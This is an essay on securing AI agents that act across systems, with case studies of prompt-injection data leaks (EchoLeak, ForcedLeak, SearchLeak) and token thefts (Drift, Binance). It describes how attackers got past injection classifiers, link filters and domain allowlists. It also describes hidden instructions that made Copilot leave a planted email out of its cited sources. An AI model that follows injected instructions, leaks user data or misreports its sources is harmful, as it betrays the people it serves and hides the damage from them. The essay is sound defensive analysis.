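# Security architecture for AI agents that act across system boundaries

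## How AI agents work across systems, and what can go wrong at the boundaries

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop, calls tools and acts on the results. A tool is a function the agent can call, such as "search mail", "query the customer database" or "send payment". Early chatbots mostly produced text for a person to read, but agents also change things by editing code, booking meetings and sending messages, often across several systems in one task. They do this with permissions that belong to the person or company they work for.

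The systems an AI agent works across have different owners and different rules about who may write to them. A trust boundary is the line between two parts of a system that different parties control, or that deserve different trust. Agents largely work by carrying text across these boundaries, so a weakness on one side can become a way into the other. A system's attack surface is all the points through which an attacker can influence it or take data out of it. How bad an attack is depends heavily on what the agent can reach. Natanzi and Tang (2026), in *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities*, observe that the same text can be harmless in a sealed-off chatbot and dangerous in an agent that can write to a database.

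### The agent loop

OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, is a useful example because the company publishes its code and one of its engineers has described its loop in detail. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) explains that a user starts with a request, such as adding an architecture diagram to a project's README file. The program around the model, called the harness, then assembles a prompt from standing instructions, descriptions of the available tools, some notes on the local machine and, at the end, the request. This text is the model's context, which is all the information it has available when it chooses its next step.

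The model returns either a final answer or a request for a tool call. In Bolin's example, it requests the command that prints the README. The harness runs the command, appends the file's contents to the prompt and sends the whole prompt back to the model. This repeats until the model returns a final answer. A single user request can take hundreds of tool calls.

Each new prompt normally begins with an exact copy of the previous one, until the conversation grows so long that the harness replaces it with a condensed version. A line from a web page read at step 3 is therefore still in the context at step 40, when the agent may be using a much more powerful tool for a different part of the job.

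The tools also come from different places. Codex runs its own command-line tool in a sandbox, an environment that limits which files and network addresses the tool can access. Users can add outside tools, usually through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting AI applications to external tools and data. Outside tools appear in the same list as the built-in ones, but the Codex sandbox does not cover them, and whoever runs them has to supply the safeguards.

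### Instructions and data in one channel

Each item in a Codex prompt carries a role label: system, developer, user or assistant, in descending order of priority. These labels are only a soft trust boundary. They indicate how much weight the model should give each item, and training can make a model respect them most of the time, but no separate mechanism stops low-priority text from shaping the output. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, explains that this is because the model has no separate internal categories for data and instructions. It only predicts the next token, a word or piece of a word, from all the text so far.

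SQL injection, the older attack in that title, has a fix that prompt injection lacks. In SQL injection, a website pastes a visitor's text into a database command, so a visitor who types database code can make the database run it. Developers solved this with parameterised queries, which keep the command and the visitor's text separate so the database cannot interpret the text as a command. The programmer Simon Willison coined the term "prompt injection" by analogy in 2022, because developers were again mixing trusted and untrusted content. David C accepts the comparison but thinks it gives web developers false hope that an equivalent of the parameterised query will be found, which may never happen.

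In a direct prompt injection, the attacker is the user. Indirect prompt injection matters more for agents, and it happens when an attacker hides instructions in content that the agent reads while working for someone else. Greshake, Endres and colleagues introduced the idea in *Not what you've signed up for* (2023) and argued that when applications built on language models process untrusted text, it is analogous to running untrusted code. One of their targets was Microsoft's Bing Chat, which could read the page the user had open in Edge. Instructions on the page affected the model even when a human visitor could not see them. The paper also describes how an email assistant could spread an attack like a worm, by reading an infected message and sending the same instructions to other people.

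The attacker needs little skill and no access to the model, only somewhere to leave text that the agent will later read. Microsoft (2025) says the text can be hidden as white text on a white background or in non-printing characters, and that a plain text file also works. In David C's example, a recruiter uses a system to score CVs, and a candidate hides an instruction in their CV to approve it for interview.

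People give an agent documents because they want the contents to affect what it does, so a model that ignored everything in them would be of little use. *LLM Agent Capabilities Should Follow Task Intent and Context Source* (Zheng, Zhang and Mao, 2026) argues that every kind of input an agent takes is both useful and dangerous because it influences later behaviour. A defender wants each input to have the right kind of influence, which is much harder to specify than a rule that it should have no influence at all.

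### The confused deputy

*The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes an earlier, related problem through a nearly true story from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Customers used a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form a machine can run. Tymshare had given the compiler permission to write to a system directory so it could record usage statistics there. The company's billing records were in the same directory. Customers could choose a file for the compiler's debugging output. When one customer named the billing file, the operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission, and the debugging output replaced the billing records.

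Hardy says the compiler's code was correct when it was written and became wrong when someone gave the compiler the extra permission. The compiler had authority from both Tymshare and the customer, and no way to specify which authority it was using for a given write. It was a confused deputy, a program that an outsider tricks into using authority it holds for its owner.

An agent that reads a stranger's email while holding its user's mail permissions is in the same position. If the email contains an instruction to forward private messages and the agent follows it, the attacker has no need to steal a password, and every access check passes because the agent is allowed to read and send mail.

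Hardy's remedy was the capability, which identifies a file and authorises its holder to write to it. The customer supplies a capability for the debugging file and Tymshare supplies one for the statistics file, so the compiler never needs to apply Tymshare's authority to a file name the customer typed. This works because the compiler's code writes the two outputs in separate places, and a programmer can attach the right capability to each. An agent, by contrast, uses one model with one context to choose both what to send and where to send it. David C therefore calls language models inherently confusable deputies. In his view, developers can reduce the risk and the damage, but a language model may be the wrong component for a system that cannot tolerate the remaining risk.

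Zheng and colleagues try to restore some of the missing structure. In their example, a user asks an agent to extract tables from two PDFs and file one issue, a kind of bug report, in a named repository on the code-hosting site GitHub. Hidden text in one PDF names the attacker's repository instead. A list of permitted tools doesn't prevent this, because the user did ask the agent to file an issue. A PDF may legitimately supply table values, and perhaps some wording for the issue, but never the repository. The same error can happen without an attacker if the agent mistakes a table header for the repository name.

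In Zheng and colleagues' design, the model only proposes a tool call, and ordinary code then checks that each field of the call came from a source allowed to fill it. They replayed 3,746 security-sensitive events from four existing test sets, and the checker accepted no unsafe action. When they merged all the sources into one trusted category, it wrongly accepted 3,593 of the 3,823 events it should have refused, or 94%. This is good evidence that the checker's ability to block unsafe actions depends mostly on knowing where each value came from. It is weaker evidence about deployment, because the events were recordings and the researchers left attackers who adapt to the checker for later research.

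### Access tokens, scopes and least privilege

Agents usually get their authority from access tokens, digital credentials that let a program act on an account within stated limits. Most web services issue them under a framework called OAuth. Without OAuth, someone who wanted an outside service to fetch their files had to give that service their password. A break-in at the service then exposed everything the password protected, and the only way to cut the service off was to change the password, which cut off every other service as well. *The OAuth 2.1 Authorization Framework* (2020), a draft from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards, replaces the password with a token that has a specific lifetime and a specific scope, the set of things it permits. The IETF's 2021 draft gives the example of a printing service that can fetch a customer's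 photos from a photo-sharing site without seeing the customer's password.

A token's scope limits what its holder may do, but does not record who prompted a particular request. If the scope covers reading all mail and sending mail, it also permits forwarding the inbox to a stranger. Narrow scopes do not stop an agent from becoming confused, but they limit the damage a confused agent can do.

Narrow scopes follow the principle of least privilege, which gives a component only the access its task needs. The classic statement is in Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 tutorial paper, *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*. Its first section, *Basic Principles of Information Protection*, gives eight design principles, several of which fit agents well. "Fail-safe defaults" means that access is denied unless someone has granted it, so a mistake tends to cause a refusal, which people notice,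 rather than a silent leak. "Complete mediation" means that the system checks every access to every object for authority. "Least common mechanism" means limiting what users share, since every shared mechanism is a possible path for information between them. An agent's context is an extreme case of a shared mechanism because it brings together a stranger's email, the company's files and the user's request.

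The case for building protection in from the start also goes back to this work. Saltzer and Schroeder point out that security is a negative requirement, because the system must prevent all unauthorised use. Nobody can demonstrate this by running the system, since the flaws do not show up in normal use. They therefore relied on structure, and on keeping the protective parts small and simple enough for people to inspect line by line. In *Protection in Multics*, Saltzer claims that the designers of Multics, an early shared operating system, let protection influence the whole design to a unique extent. He also admits that they put some of the principles into words only during the design. In the 1975 paper, Saltzer and Schroeder offer their principles as warnings rather than absolute rules, so a violation is a reason to look harder at that part of the system.

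Least privilege is harder to apply to an agent than to a conventional program, because a programmer can declare which files a program needs before it runs, whereas an agent's needs depend on what someone asks it to do. One solution is to grant permissions for each task and withdraw them afterwards. Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), a brief from an industry body for AI developers, treats this as promising but notes that it makes agents less convenient to use. Much of an agent's appeal lies in handling recurring chores, such as updating a calendar every day from the inbox, and it is less useful for these if it has to ask for access each time.

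### Deterministic controls and probabilistic defences

Some defences against injection are probabilistic, meaning that a trained model or filter stops most attacks but is not guaranteed to stop the next one. Microsoft uses several. Its Spotlighting technique marks outside text so the model can distinguish it from the user's instructions, for instance by inserting a special character between words or encoding the whole passage. Its Prompt Shields product is a classifier trained on known attacks.

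A deterministic control is a rule that ordinary code enforces and that applies the same way whatever the model outputs. One example is the scope check on an access token. Code can also block data theft through images. An injected instruction can make the model include in its answer an image whose web address contains stolen data. The user's browser then requests the image, which sends the data to the attacker's server without anyone clicking. After the security researcher Johann Rehberger reported a flaw of this kind, Microsoft blocked the technique in code. The model may still follow the injected instruction, but the data no longer leaves through the image request.

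Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, sharply criticizes filtering products that advertise a 95% catch rate, which he considers a failing grade in web security. Simple arithmetic supports him. If each attempt had an independent 5% chance of getting through, an attacker with 20 attempts would succeed at least once about 64% of the time. Real attempts are not independent, so the figure is only illustrative, but an attacker can keep rephrasing an instruction and learn from failures.

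Deterministic controls have a different weakness, because they guarantee only what their rules cover. A rule that blocks images doesn't stop data from leaking through the address of a clickable link. Microsoft also describes a channel that leaks one bit at a time through whether the agent calls a tool. Nobody yet has a deterministic way to detect an injection, so Microsoft layers both kinds of control and tries to ensure that a successful injection does no harm. The most ambitious deterministic approach is information-flow control, which labels data by secrecy and trustworthiness and blocks actions that break rules about the labels.

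Code can only partly enforce human approval. It can guarantee that no message is sent before a person clicks "send", but not that the person read the message.

### Counting the routes

An agent is open to data theft if it has what Willison calls the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to content an attacker could have written, and the ability to communicate externally. People easily give an agent all three because each connector they add looks reasonable by itself. A single connector can also provide all three. Willison cites a GitHub connector that could read public issues, which anyone can file, read private code, and publish changes where outsiders would see them.

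An attacker can extract private data through an agent along a route that runs from the attacker's text in one source, through the data in one private store, to the outside through one channel. Suppose an agent reads three sources outsiders can write to (web pages, shared documents and a public bug tracker), can access four private stores (files, a calendar, a customer database and private code), and has two outbound channels (web requests and chat messages). Since everything passes through the same context, any source can combine with any store and any channel, which gives 3 × 4 × 2 = 24 routes.

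Now the owner connects a mailbox. Strangers can write to it, it holds private messages, and the agent can send mail from it. Each factor therefore goes up by one, and the number of routes rises from 24 to 4 × 5 × 3 = 60. One of the 36 new routes stays within the mailbox. The other 35 combine mail with some other system, so a security review of the mail connector alone would miss nearly all of them.

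These figures count routes, so an agent with 60 is not necessarily two and a half times as likely to leak data as one with 24. Some routes may be well guarded, and others may be of no use to anyone. The count also leaves out harm that needs no private data, such as phishing messages sent from the user's account. It does show where removing access helps. Removing one of the 60-route agent's three outbound channels leaves 40 routes, and removing all three leaves none.

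Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns this into a design rule. Within one session, an agent that works without supervision should have at most two of three properties: it processes untrustworthy input, it can access sensitive systems or private data, and it can change things or communicate externally. The developer of an email assistant, for example, could accept mail only from trusted senders, deny the assistant access to sensitive data, or require a person to check drafts to untrusted recipients. Each restriction would break the attack chain, but would also remove something people want from an email assistant. Meta presents the rule as a supplement to least privilege and concedes that a design that follows it can still fail if a user blindly confirms a warning.

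Recent incidents, standards, working designs and legal rulings bear on three questions that this arithmetic cannot answer. How does acting across systems widen the attack surface in practice? Must designers build in security and privacy from the start, or can they add them later? How do transparency and interoperability standards affect context sharing and anyone's ability to explain a decision that emerged from several systems?

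## EchoLeak: an outside email that made Microsoft 365 Copilot leak internal data

EchoLeak is a chain of flaws in Microsoft 365 Copilot, the AI assistant in Word, Outlook, Teams and Microsoft's other office programs. An outsider could send an employee one email and receive confidential company data on their own server, even if the employee never opened the email or clicked on anything. Researchers at the startup Aim Security found the chain and reported it to Microsoft in January 2025. The public catalogue of software vulnerabilities lists it as CVE-2025-32711. The Spanish cybersecurity institute INCIBE's record of the flaw, *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), rates its severity at 9.3 out of 10.

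### One email and one ordinary question

*Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025) is the discoverers' account. Copilot answers a question by searching the user's company data for relevant passages and adding them to the model's context, a method known as retrieval-augmented generation. It could search the user's mailbox, OneDrive, Office files and Teams chats, and the company's internal SharePoint sites. Only employees could use Copilot, but anyone could send an employee an email, which Copilot could then retrieve when it searched the mailbox.

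The victim only had to ask Copilot a routine work question. Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, a case study based on public material, give the examples of requesting a summary of recent emails or information about a project. Aim accurately called the attack "zero-click", but the term can suggest that the victim did nothing at all. Goldman (2025), in *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked*, wrote that Copilot scans the user's mail in the background. According to Ravia, however, the email has no effect until a question causes Copilot to retrieve it.

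The attacker therefore had to write an email that would match questions they could not see. Ravia's team did not know how Copilot's search worked internally, but many such systems turn each passage into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for passages with similar meanings, and retrieve the passages whose embeddings are closest to the question's. A short email gets one embedding and matches few questions. The team wrote a long one, which the system would split into many passages, and gave its sections headings on different personnel matters, such as onboarding and leave. Ravia reports that the email came up for questions on various topics but gives no rate, so it is unclear how often a real victim would have triggered the attack.

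### The four safeguards

Microsoft ran a classifier over incoming text to catch injected instructions before they reached the model. Aim's researchers got past it by writing the email as though its instructions were for the human recipient, with no mention of AI or Copilot. Ravia notes that good collections of real injections for training such a classifier are scarce. More training data may not be enough, because colleagues and clients send each other instructions all day, and a classifier strict enough to stop every email that asks someone to gather information would also block a lot of normal business email.

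Copilot could not send email by itself, so the attacker's hidden instructions got data out by making the model write a link to the attacker's server and put the most sensitive information in its context into the link's address. Opening the link would send that information to the server, which could log the address. Microsoft had designed Copilot to remove external links from its answers before users saw them. But Copilot formats its answers in Markdown, a simple text notation with more than one way to write a link, and the filter missed one of the less common forms.

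This attack already worked, but it required a click. To avoid that, the researchers had the model write an image instead, because browsers load images automatically. The image got through the same gap in the filter, but the page's Content Security Policy blocked it. This policy lists the domains the browser may load images from, and the attacker's server was not on the list, so the browser refused to contact it.

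The Content Security Policy's list of allowed domains was the last safeguard to fail. It had about thirty entries, nearly all Microsoft's own domains, and the researchers searched these for a service that would fetch another address on request. They found one in SharePoint, but it worked only if the victim accepted an invitation to the attacker's site. A service in Teams did not require this. The browser requested an image from Teams, which the policy allowed, and a Teams server then requested the attacker's address, which contained the stolen data. The policy did not block the server's request because a Content Security Policy restricts only the browser.

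Copilot normally names the documents behind an answer, and a reference to a stranger's email might have made the victim suspicious. The attacker therefore included an instruction never to refer to the email, supposedly for compliance reasons, and the model left it out of the sources. Reddy and Gujral say the victim would have seen nothing more alarming than a broken image. Copilot's list of sources was not a reliable record of what had shaped the answer, because text in the model's context could change the list. If the search code had kept a log of the passages it retrieved, the email would have appeared there whatever the model wrote.

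The attack could take anything in the model's context, including the chat history, the passages Copilot had retrieved and details such as the user's name. This is less than everything Copilot could reach, since it retrieves only some of the company's data for each question. But when an employee asks about a confidential project, the retrieved passages are likely to be confidential too.

### From report to disclosure

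Adir Gruss, Aim's chief technology officer, told Goldman that the team spent about three months reverse-engineering Copilot. After the January report, Microsoft attempted a fix in April, then found further security issues around the flaw in May. Reddy and Gujral date the full fix to May. Microsoft applied the fix on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install. Aim waited until the fix was complete and published on June 11, 2025. Gruss thought five months was very long for a flaw like this, and attributed the delay partly to the time needed to involve the right teams at Microsoft and explain a new kind of problem to them.

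Microsoft said in its disclosure that it had found no exploitation in the wild, according to SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration*, and Aim knew of no affected customers. Victims would have had little to report, so this assurance depends mostly on what Microsoft itself could detect. Ravia writes that, to the team's knowledge, no administrator setting or change in user behaviour would have prevented the attack.

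### Why the layers did not add up

EchoLeak shows how multiplying the failure rates of layered defences can overstate their protection. If four independent filters each stopped 90% of attacks, only one attack in 10,000 would get through all of them. But the researchers worked on the safeguards one at a time, and a gap in a fixed rule remains open on every attempt. A link notation that a filter does not recognise gets past it every time, and so does an image request to an approved domain. The layers made the attack chain slower to discover, but they did little to stop it once someone had put it together.

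Only two components were faulty: the classifier missed an injection, and the link filter had an obvious gap. The rest worked more or less as designed. The search retrieved text that matched the question, the browser loaded an image from an approved domain, and Teams fetched content from an address it received. Each check covered only one step of the path by which an outsider's email caused text from an internal file to go to an outside server.

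Ravia proposes the term "LLM scope violation" for attacks like this, in which instructions from an untrusted source make the model use trusted data without the user's consent. They are instances of Hardy's confused deputy problem.

Willison describes EchoLeak as an extended version of an attack that had already appeared in a dozen products (*Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*, 2025). The security company Checkmarx found leaks through image requests in both Microsoft Copilot Chat and Google Gemini, and suspects that most agents have similar problems.

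### ForcedLeak and the five-dollar domain

Seven weeks after the EchoLeak disclosure, researchers at Noma Labs reported ForcedLeak, a similar attack on Agentforce, Salesforce's platform for building business agents. Their report gives its severity as 9.4 out of 10 (Nytro, 2025, *ForcedLeak*, a full repost on a security forum).

The attacker got in through Web-to-Lead, a feature that creates a sales lead in the company's customer database when a website visitor or conference attendee fills in a form. The form's name, company and email fields held between 40 and 80 characters, too few for a complex instruction, but its description field held 42,000. The attacker's text stayed in the database until an employee asked the agent to deal with the lead. In Noma's test, the employee asked the agent to check the lead, respond to the lead's questions and draft an email with the results. The agent looked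 up the email addresses of the company's other leads and put them into an image URL.

An employee could well make such a request, but it comes close to telling the agent to do whatever the lead wrote. ForcedLeak therefore needed a more specific action from its victim than EchoLeak did. It also affected only organisations that had Web-to-Lead switched on (Paganini, 2025, *ForcedLeak flaw in Salesforce Agentforce exposes CRM data via Prompt Injection*).

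Salesforce, like Microsoft, restricted images to a list of approved domains. One domain stayed on the list after Salesforce's ownership of it expired, and Noma's researchers bought it for $5. The browser would then send the data straight to a server they controlled, so they did not need a relay like the one in Teams.

Noma also criticises Agentforce for answering a question about what colour red and yellow make, taking this as a sign that the agent's boundaries were too loose. This is weaker evidence than the rest of the report, because an agent confined to sales matters would still have looked up the email addresses of sales leads, which is the data that leaked.

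### Which boundary would have stopped each attack

After incidents like these, people often say that a better architecture would have prevented them. An article from the technology publisher O'Reilly makes this case, using ForcedLeak as its main example. It argues that developers should assume an attacker will fool the model, and should check every action the agent proposes with a deterministic rule, such as a payment limit.

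This works well for payments, but such a check might not have stopped either leak. Copilot and Agentforce each wrote an answer, and the user's browser sent the data while displaying that answer. Neither product sent the data with a tool call, so a check on tool calls alone would have had nothing to examine. The article's policy would also enforce rules about approved destinations, but ForcedLeak's destination was approved. Both products already had fixed rules in ordinary code, and the attacks got past them. To be testable, the claim about architecture must specify a particular boundary.

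For EchoLeak, one such boundary would keep outside email out of any answer that uses internal files. Reddy and Gujral suggest that Copilot should draw each answer from sources at a single level of trust, internal by default, and include outside content only when the user asks for it. They write that EchoLeak "fails by design" if Copilot never uses unknown outsiders' emails to answer questions about internal projects. Their table of defences, however, marks an internal-only default as failing to stop an automatic leak. They ran no experiments, so the table is theoretical, and their claim seems right for a strict version of the rule, because an email that never enters the context cannot influence the answer.

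The strict version would block useful work, though. Suppose an account manager asks Copilot whether a client's latest complaint matches what the company promised in the contract. The complaint is in an outside email and the contract is in an internal file, so Copilot would have to refuse or answer using only one of them. Companies connect an assistant to both email and internal files largely to answer questions like this. The rule would also leave some risk, because a malicious email could still expose other outsiders' emails when a user asked for a summary of them.

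That boundary would make no sense for ForcedLeak, because the agent's job is to read what outsiders have written. A better one would limit the agent to a single lead's record while it handles that lead, so the injected instructions could retrieve only what the attacker had typed into the form. The agent would lose much less functionality this way. It could not check for duplicate leads or compare the new lead with existing customers in the same task, but it could still draft a reply, and an employee could run the comparison separately.

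A rule barring Copilot's answers from containing images or clickable links that lead outside the company would have stopped both leaks. Without the image, the browser makes no request, so the approved list no longer matters. Users would lose pictures from the web and clickable links to outside sources, which help them check answers, and would have to copy outside addresses by hand. For most office work, this seems a smaller loss than separating outside mail from internal files. The rule would not stop an agent that can send email from leaking data that way.

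Information-flow control is a middle option between these, since it could block only the outgoing requests that carry internal text. Training can make a model less likely to follow instructions in an email like Aim's, but it would not have closed the gap in the link filter or removed the Teams service from the approved list.

### The fixes the vendors chose

Both vendors left outside text and internal data together in the context and mainly worked on blocking the ways data could leave. Salesforce regained control of the expired domain and stopped agents from sending output to untrusted addresses, according to SecurityWeek's *Salesforce AI Hack Enabled CRM Data Theft*. The address restriction took effect on September 8, 2025, 42 days after Noma reported the flaw to Salesforce and before Noma published its findings on September 25.

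Customers had to do some of the work. TechNadu's *Salesforce to Enforce Trusted URLs for Agentforce and Einstein AI* warned administrators to list every outside domain their agents used or face disruption. Salesforce has kept this approach for a newer product. Its *Add Trusted URLs for Agentforce Coworker (Beta)* explains that the product removes web addresses by default, so an administrator who connects Google Drive must also add it to the trusted list. The default is safe, but each addition depends on an administrator's judgement about a domain, and Salesforce had already made this kind of mistake with its own list.

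Microsoft has published less detail about its fix. Reddy and Gujral report that Copilot now strips embedded images and the overlooked kind of link from incoming outside content, and that Microsoft reportedly added options to restrict Copilot's use of external communications. An organisation can therefore choose the stricter boundary if it accepts less help from Copilot with those communications. In its July 2025 account of its defences, Microsoft also points to sensitivity labels, which companies can use to stop Copilot from summarising particular files. These labels limit what a successful attack can take, but employees lose Copilot's help with the labelled files.

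These fixes apply to images and links, so they do not stop later attacks on both products that send data out by email. CSO Online's *Copilot and Agentforce fall to form-based prompt injection tricks* (2026) reports that the security firm Capsule Security disclosed the attacks in April 2026, and that they again began with text in a form. Security Boulevard's *Microsoft and Salesforce Patch AI Agent Flaws That Could Leak Sensitive Data* (2026) describes how text in a public lead form could make Agentforce email out lead data, and how a SharePoint form could make a Copilot agent send customer data to an attacker's address.

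Salesforce responded by requiring human confirmation by default when an agent sends email, according to Claw Times, a small news site that cites VentureBeat. The confirmation step is a real boundary, but it removes some of the automation companies buy agents for. Checkmarx has described an attack, Lies-in-the-Loop, that gets around human approval of an agent's actions.

Copilot's approved list failed again. Varonis' *SearchLeak* (June 2026), published after Microsoft had fixed the flaw, describes a one-click attack on Copilot's enterprise search. The victim clicked a link to a genuine Microsoft address containing instructions, which Copilot treated as the user's own query. Keeping outside email away from internal files would not have helped, because no email had to enter the context. Copilot neutralised images in an answer only after it had finished writing it, but the browser requested the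 image while the answer was still appearing on the screen.

The request went to Bing, which was on the approved list and has an image search that fetches any address a user supplies. Bing therefore had the same role as Teams in EchoLeak. Ravia had published a list of approved domains a year earlier, and Bing was already on it. Varonis advises security teams to treat any approved domain that fetches addresses on request as a possible route for data leaks, and to clean an AI system's output as the browser displays it instead of afterwards.

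## The Drift and Binance thefts: what stolen access to an AI tool opens up

EchoLeak and ForcedLeak were demonstrations by security researchers, but in two other cases attackers did real damage. In August 2025, attackers used stolen tokens belonging to Drift, an AI chat agent for sales teams, to copy data from its customers' Salesforce accounts. In October 2026, hackers took about $6.3 billion in cryptocurrency from the exchange Binance after using one of the company's AI tools to get closer to its wallets. The Drift attackers didn't need to fool a language model, because the stolen tokens worked without one. It is still unclear whether the Binance attackers fooled one.

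### From a code repository to Salesforce accounts

Drift belonged to Salesloft, a sales software company. A company that wanted Drift to use its customer records authorised it to connect to Salesforce, and Drift received OAuth tokens. Some were refresh tokens, which a program exchanges for a new access token when the old one expires, so that nobody has to log in again. Tokens like these are standing credentials, which keep working until they expire or someone revokes them, even when nobody is using the agent. A chat agent that answers website visitors at night needs standing credentials because no employee is there to approve each connection.

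Infosecurity Magazine's *Salesloft* quotes the company's description of the break-in. Between March and June 2025, the attackers used Salesloft's GitHub account to download code, add a guest user and set up automated workflows. They also explored the systems that ran Salesloft and Drift. They then entered Drift's environment on Amazon Web Services (AWS), a cloud computing service, and took the tokens for customers' connections.

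CyberScoop pointed out that Salesloft had not explained how the attackers got into GitHub, how they got from there into AWS, or why the tokens were in the cloud environment. According to *The Salesloft–Drift Breach* (2025), by the security company SpecterOps, whoever controlled GitHub could also control AWS, because Salesloft kept its deployment secrets in GitHub. These are the credentials that let automated jobs install software on its servers. This explanation fits the order of events in Salesloft's statement, but the statement does not confirm it.

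Google Threat Intelligence Group found that the attackers used the tokens against Salesforce customers from August 8, 2025, until at least August 18, exporting large volumes of data. ThaiCERT's *UNC6395 Targets Salesloft in Drift OAuth Token Theft Campaign* (2025) lists support cases, accounts, users and sales opportunities among the records taken. The attackers searched these records for more credentials, including AWS access keys and tokens for Snowflake, a cloud data service. Support cases can contain credentials because people asking for technical help sometimes paste in a password or key. These credentials can open systems that Drift was never connected to, and they still work after Drift loses its access.

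The usual figure for the theft's scale comes from Google, which told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of more than 700 "potentially impacted" organisations, so fewer may have lost data.

Salesloft confirmed the breach on August 19 and revoked every connection between Drift and Salesforce the next day, according to the security company Field Effect. Salesforce then disabled its integrations with all of Salesloft's products. On August 28, Google confirmed that the attackers also had tokens for Drift Email, which gave them limited access to connected Google Workspace accounts. Lowenstein's *Security Orgs Now Publicizing Impact Beyond Salesloft-Salesforce Integrations* reports that Google revoked those tokens and blocked Drift from Workspace, and advises companies to treat anything they had connected to Drift as potentially compromised. Salesloft took Drift offline and replaced the affected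 credentials, Cyber Daily reported. Mandiant, the Google-owned security firm investigating for Salesloft, later verified that the Salesloft and Drift systems were separate, according to Help Net Security's *Salesloft Drift data breach*.

### One supplier, many customers

SpecterOps explains the breach through the "clean source principle", which holds that everything a system's security depends on must be as trustworthy as the system itself. A company that switched on Drift created a path from Salesloft's cloud servers into its own Salesforce account, so its records were only as safe as those servers. Requiring a strong password and a second login step from every employee would not have kept the attackers out, because a token stands for a login that has already succeeded.

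A shared supplier adds a danger that counting one agent's routes leaves out, because a single break-in can expose many unrelated customers. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 700 companies each keep their own tokens and each has a 1% chance of a break-in each year. About seven of them will lose their tokens in a typical year. If one supplier keeps all the tokens and has the same 1% chance, the average is still seven a year, but most years have no losses and about once in 100 years all 700 companies lose their tokens together.

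The supplier may well guard its tokens better than a typical customer would, which lowers the average risk of theft. But a token store that gives access to 700 companies is worth months of an attacker's time, and the Drift attackers spent months. Saltzer and Schroeder warned about this sort of sharing in their principle of least common mechanism. Drift could instead have left each refresh token with the customer and received a short-lived access token for each piece of work. This would have removed the single store, but every customer would have had to run a token service, which many small companies would do badly or not at all.

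### Five months inside Binance

Binance's first explanation, its *Security Incident Update* of October 30, 2026, came within a day of the theft. It suggested that attackers had compromised the laptop of an engineer who deploys software, used it to reach a service container (an isolated environment that runs a single service), and submitted withdrawals. A day later, the chief executive, Richard Teng, said the attackers had destroyed their tools and traces as they went, according to *FBI blames N. Korea's TraderTraitor for Binance theft* (Greig, 2026), which also reports that the company found "additional points of breach". Binance therefore had to reconstruct its later account from damaged evidence, and *A Binance engineer thought he was interviewing for a job* (Nam, 2026) describes that account as an initial assessment.

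That account came out on November 3, and Constantin (2026) summarises it in *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack*. In June, an engineer on the wallet team downloaded a developer tool that the attackers had tampered with. Binance noticed, replaced the computer and reset the engineer's credentials, but by then the attackers knew what the engineer worked on and with whom.

In September, the attackers posed as a project director at a company that did not exist and approached a second engineer, who was looking for a new job. After several interviews, they asked the engineer to download a coding test, which contained malware. Tsai (2026), in *Binance Heist*, quotes The Register's report that the malware replaced part of a legitimate development tool with a malicious version and contacted the attackers' server. Binance's security software did not immediately detect it.

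On October 20, working from a compromised computer, the attackers used one of Binance's internal AI tools to help them take over the machines of two wallet developers. Nine days later, they used stolen credentials to run a script against the wallet-signing service, the software that authorises transfers out of Binance's wallets. In four minutes they moved 233.46 million units of the cryptocurrency XRP out of five hot (internet-connected) wallets. They then moved on to bitcoin and other currencies.

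Binance found no evidence that any wallet's private key had leaked. If this is right, the attackers got Binance's own software to use the keys without ever holding them. The signing service, which is ordinary code, would then be a confused deputy in Hardy's sense, much like the Tymshare compiler.

The FBI and the US Secret Service blamed TraderTraitor, a North Korean hacking group. North Korea denies it. By November 3, Binance counted about $2.85 billion of the stolen assets, around 45% of the total, as frozen or intercepted. It has promised to cover all customer losses.

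### What the AI tool could reach

Constantin's summary and the list of key facts in Reuters' *Binance hackers used fake job interview in $6.3 bil. attack* (2026) both describe the tool only as an internal AI tool. Neither specifies which systems the tool could reach, what permissions it used, or whether the attackers typed requests into it, planted text for it to read, or took credentials from it. At a minimum, the tool helped attackers who already held a compromised computer gain control of the systems of two people who worked on wallets.

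The tool's importance depends on those missing details. If it acted with the permissions of the engineer whose computer the attackers had compromised, they could have done the same things by hand, and the tool mostly saved them time. If it had wider permissions of its own, it gave them access the engineer didn't have. It may also have stored tokens for other systems, as Drift did on a larger scale.

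Neither account suggests that the tool touched the signing service. A different credential may have mattered more at that stage. Tsai quotes a Hacker News commenter who thinks the worst failure was a container deployment token on the computer of someone the commenter calls Engineer C. Such a token lets its holder install software on the company's servers. The commenter argues that a company of Binance's size should let only an automated build system do this, so that no engineer has a token that could be stolen. This fits Binance's early mention of a service container, but it is the commenter's interpretation and does not establish how the attackers got in.

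### What better tokens would have stopped

Tokens that expire sooner are useful to a thief for less time. The Drift attackers used stolen tokens over at least ten days, so a one-day limit could have cut the theft short, provided it applied to the refresh tokens. A one-hour access token gives little protection if the thief can keep renewing it. But a one-day limit would make each customer log in again every day to keep the chat agent running.

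Single-use refresh tokens avoid this inconvenience. Each time the agent renews its access, the server cancels the old refresh token and issues a new one. If a thief and the real agent both present the same token, the reuse shows that it was copied, and the server can cut the connection. At Drift, this could have exposed the theft within hours of the first use. It would have worked less well if the attackers were still inside Drift's cloud environment, where they could have kept copying the replacements.

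Short credential lifetimes would also have given limited protection at Binance, because the attackers still controlled the developers' systems. The theft came nine days after the takeover, so a one-day credential stolen at the start would have expired. But the attackers could have waited for a developer's next login and taken the new credential. Short lifetimes work best against a thief who copies a credential and then loses access.

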